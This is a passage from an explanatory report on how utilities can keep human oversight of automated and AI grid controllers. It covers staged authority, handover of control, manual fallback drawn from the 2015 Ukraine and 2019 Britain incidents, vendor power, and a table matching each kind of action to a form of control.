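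*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 report from two international standards bodies, covers AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems. It discusses using AI within a safety function, using AI to develop one, and using conventional safety functions with equipment that AI controls. Sharma and Pursiainen point to the last of these when they argue for limited autonomy in infrastructure.

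The document also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods. For the third, no known methods are sufficient. If a grid controller falls into the third class, it is sensible to leave protection to a conventional device. The document is a technical report, which describes methods and sets no requirements, so citing it doesn't prove that a utility's system is safe.

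Google has used a learned controller to cool its data centres within limits set by human operators. According to accounts Google and its AI company DeepMind published in 2018, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the best settings that satisfy its safety constraints. It discards actions in which it has low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over if the AI fails.

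By the companies' own figures, energy savings were 12 percent at first and around 30 percent after nine months. In a 2022 paper, Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of 9 and 13 percent from a learned controller in live tests at two other sites.

The local check and the fallback resemble run-time assurance, but the companies' accounts include no proof that the fallback could recover from every state the AI might reach. The case shows that a learned controller can run large physical equipment within limits set by people. It provides much less evidence about power grids. Cooling changes over minutes, and a company can move computing work away from an overheating building, but a grid can fail in seconds and its operators cannot move customers elsewhere.

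### Authority granted in stages

Google's earlier system recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. When the AI began applying settings itself, operators first limited it to a narrower range than it could have used. A utility could introduce a grid controller in similar stages. The software would first make proposals that nobody acts on, then advise operators, then take easily reversed actions on a few lines, and only later control more of the grid.

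PG&E is introducing a faster version of its fast-trip settings in this way. In extreme fire weather from 2022 to 2025, 11 of 20 ignitions on protected lines in high-risk districts happened where the equipment had a delay of more than 60 milliseconds. In 2026 the company is testing settings with no deliberate delay on 10 circuits covering 930 miles. The new settings clear a fault in about 67 milliseconds instead of 150, which cuts the fault's energy by up to 55 percent, but they may cause larger outages. PG&E will switch them on only in extreme conditions and has added sensors to help crews find faults sooner.

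A utility should extend a machine's authority only when evidence supports it, and showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the utility can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A machine that makes a thousand correct switching proposals in a row could therefore still have an error rate of one in 333. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the utility would need about 300,000 correct proposals in a row. The trials must also include the conditions the machine will face later, since its record in a mild winter is weak evidence of how it will perform in a severe one.

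The system's authority must also be reduced when conditions fall outside the range in which it was tested. The utility can define that range by temperature, voltage, demand and the number of working sensors, and specify what takes over outside it. *ISO/IEC TS 8200*, also published in 2024, deals with this transfer of control. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, the steps and resources a transfer requires, how the system should react to uncertainty during a transfer, and how to verify that control works. Sharma and Pursiainen infer from such standards that greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

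A transfer has to leave exactly one party in control. If the machine gives up control before the operator is ready, nobody is running the equipment, and if it keeps acting after the operator takes over, the two may work against each other. The transfer also has to start early enough for the operator to catch up. If a storm will take the grid outside the tested range in 20 minutes and the operator needs 15 to catch up, the transfer has to begin within five. In the final voltage rise in Spain, the grid had only 79 seconds before it began to lose synchronism, so a machine leaving its tested range there would have had to hand control to fixed-rule equipment instead of a person.

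A machine can be allowed to act alone only within a set range of conditions, but it may not detect when it has left that range, because each reading can be normal even when the combination is new. People may also be slow to withdraw authority from a machine that saves money and has not yet failed, so it is safer to withdraw authority automatically and require a person's approval to restore it.

Approving each action still makes sense when the action is slow or hard to undo. For example, a repair crew may be touching a line when it is re-energised. Keeping such approvals rare helps prevent approval fatigue.

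Utilities can also adjust this human step to the danger. In 2025 PG&E tested a tool that gives crews updated weather information after a fast-trip outage. If rain has lowered the fire risk, crews may try restoring power without inspecting the line first. They used the tool successfully 11 times. Two outages lasted less than five minutes, and the other nine averaged 21 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for all fast-trip outages that year. PG&E has not yet decided whether to adopt the tool everywhere.

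### Manual fallback

People can switch off a machine they no longer trust, but an essential service has to continue. Manual fallback is the tested ability to run the service without the automation, perhaps at reduced capacity. Montana's legislators dropped a requirement for this kind of fallback from their 2025 law.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to an alert based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The attackers also erased computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to substations, so operators couldn't simply close the breakers again from the control room and needed another way to restore power.

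Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The companies could do this because the breakers had working manual controls and some people still knew how to use them. The fallback did not restore normal operation, and the companies were still working under constraints when ICS-CERT published its alert two months later.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's electricity supply recovered quickly from a power cut, but some of the trains that used it did not. Lightning struck a transmission line shortly before 5 p.m., and an offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays automatically disconnected about a million customers. According to the technical report by National Grid ESO, which then operated the system, frequency returned to normal within about five minutes and all the customers could be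 reconnected within 45.

About 60 trains of two related types, built by Siemens, had shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Their specification required them to keep running briefly at frequencies as low as 48.5 hertz. Drivers restarted about half. The others had newer software that a driver couldn't reset, so each had to wait for a technician with a laptop. Staff evacuated passengers from 23 trains, and the disruption lasted for hours. Siemens then worked on a software change to let drivers restart the trains themselves.

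Neither case involved AI. The Ukrainian companies' own staff could restore service even though a deliberate attack had destroyed some of their equipment. The British drivers had no way to restart their trains, which were undamaged and had power available. Dozens of trains stopped at once and blocked the lines around London, although the designers of the shutdown may have considered it a harmless default.

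Fallback also depends on how many people are available. Suppose an attack opens breakers at 27 substations and a crew needs 40 minutes to reach and restore each one. Nine crews would finish in two hours, while three would need six. A utility that uses automation to cut its field staff by two-thirds would therefore triple its restoration time, even if every remaining worker is skilled. Crews also need maps, radios and local controls that work when the main computers don't. Regular practice keeps operators' skills up, but a full drill with the automation off would also reveal problems such as a missing key or a switch that only a vendor can reset.

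### The power of engineers and vendors

All these methods move decisions from the control room to the people who design and configure the equipment. An engineer who set a threshold years ago may be unknown to the people it affects, whereas an operator who disconnects a town is visible and can be questioned. The engineer's choice may also be political, as when PG&E weighs fires against power cuts. Vendors can gain power without anyone deciding to give it to them. For example, a software update removed the British train drivers' ability to restart their trains.

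Defenders of control by design can reply that a setting is easier to inspect than a decision an operator makes in an emergency. A utility can publish the setting, a regulator can review it, and an independent laboratory can test it before it affects anyone's power supply.

In California, for example, PG&E must report every month on each fast-trip outage, including its cause and duration and how many schools, hospitals and customers with medical needs it affected. The state has also asked PG&E to report any changes to the settings and explain the reasons for them. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026) would require the three large utilities to report yearly in a common format from 2027. The text that went to the commission's August meeting also rejected the utilities' objection to reporting whether the failed circuits were overhead or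 underground. According to RCRC, which represents rural counties, the version the commission adopted requires the utilities to report fast-trip outages separately and explain how changes to the settings may have affected them.

But PG&E introduced the settings in 2021, so they will have affected customers for about six years before the first of these reports. Publication also doesn't give anyone the power to change a setting. The reply is convincing only if a public body can reject or amend the settings before they take effect, and has its own engineers who can test them. Exact relay settings might help an attacker, but a utility can show these to the regulator in confidence and publish the rest, such as the expected number of outages and who is likely to lose power.

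A learned controller is harder to open to review, because the public would learn almost nothing from millions of published numerical weights. The utility can still publish the controller's limits, the design of its backup and the results of independent tests. It can also insist on contracts that let it test the vendor's product, refuse updates and restart the equipment with its own staff.

### Which form suits which action

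The choice of method depends on whether people have time to review the action, whether they can undo it, and how well they can predict what the machine will do. In the table, an action is reversible if people can undo it before it causes serious harm.

| Speed | Reversible? | Predictable? | Suitable control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast for review | Yes | Yes | Limits fixed in advance | Fast-trip settings, or the automatic reactor switching recommended after the Iberian blackout |
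| Too fast for review | Yes | No | Limits enforced by an independent safety function | A learned controller making small voltage adjustments |
| Too fast for review | No | Yes | Fixed limits and an independent safety function, both tested beforehand | Automatic load shedding that could affect a hospital |
| Too fast for review | No | No | No learned control; a fixed-rule device or a slower process instead | A learned relay able to disconnect a whole city |
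| Slow enough for review | Yes | Yes | Limits fixed in advance, with a person able to override | Automatic generation control |
| Slow enough for review | Yes | No | Authority granted in stages and withdrawn outside the tested range | A learned controller for cooling or heating buildings |
| Slow enough for review | No | Either | Human approval of each action | Re-energising a line where a crew may be working |

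If the service is essential, every row should include manual fallback, although in the fast rows it can only restore service after a failure. The same action can also belong in different rows for different customers. A two-hour power cut is reversible for most households, but may not be for someone whose breathing machine has a one-hour battery. A utility therefore needs to know who is on a line before deciding what the equipment protecting that line can do without approval.
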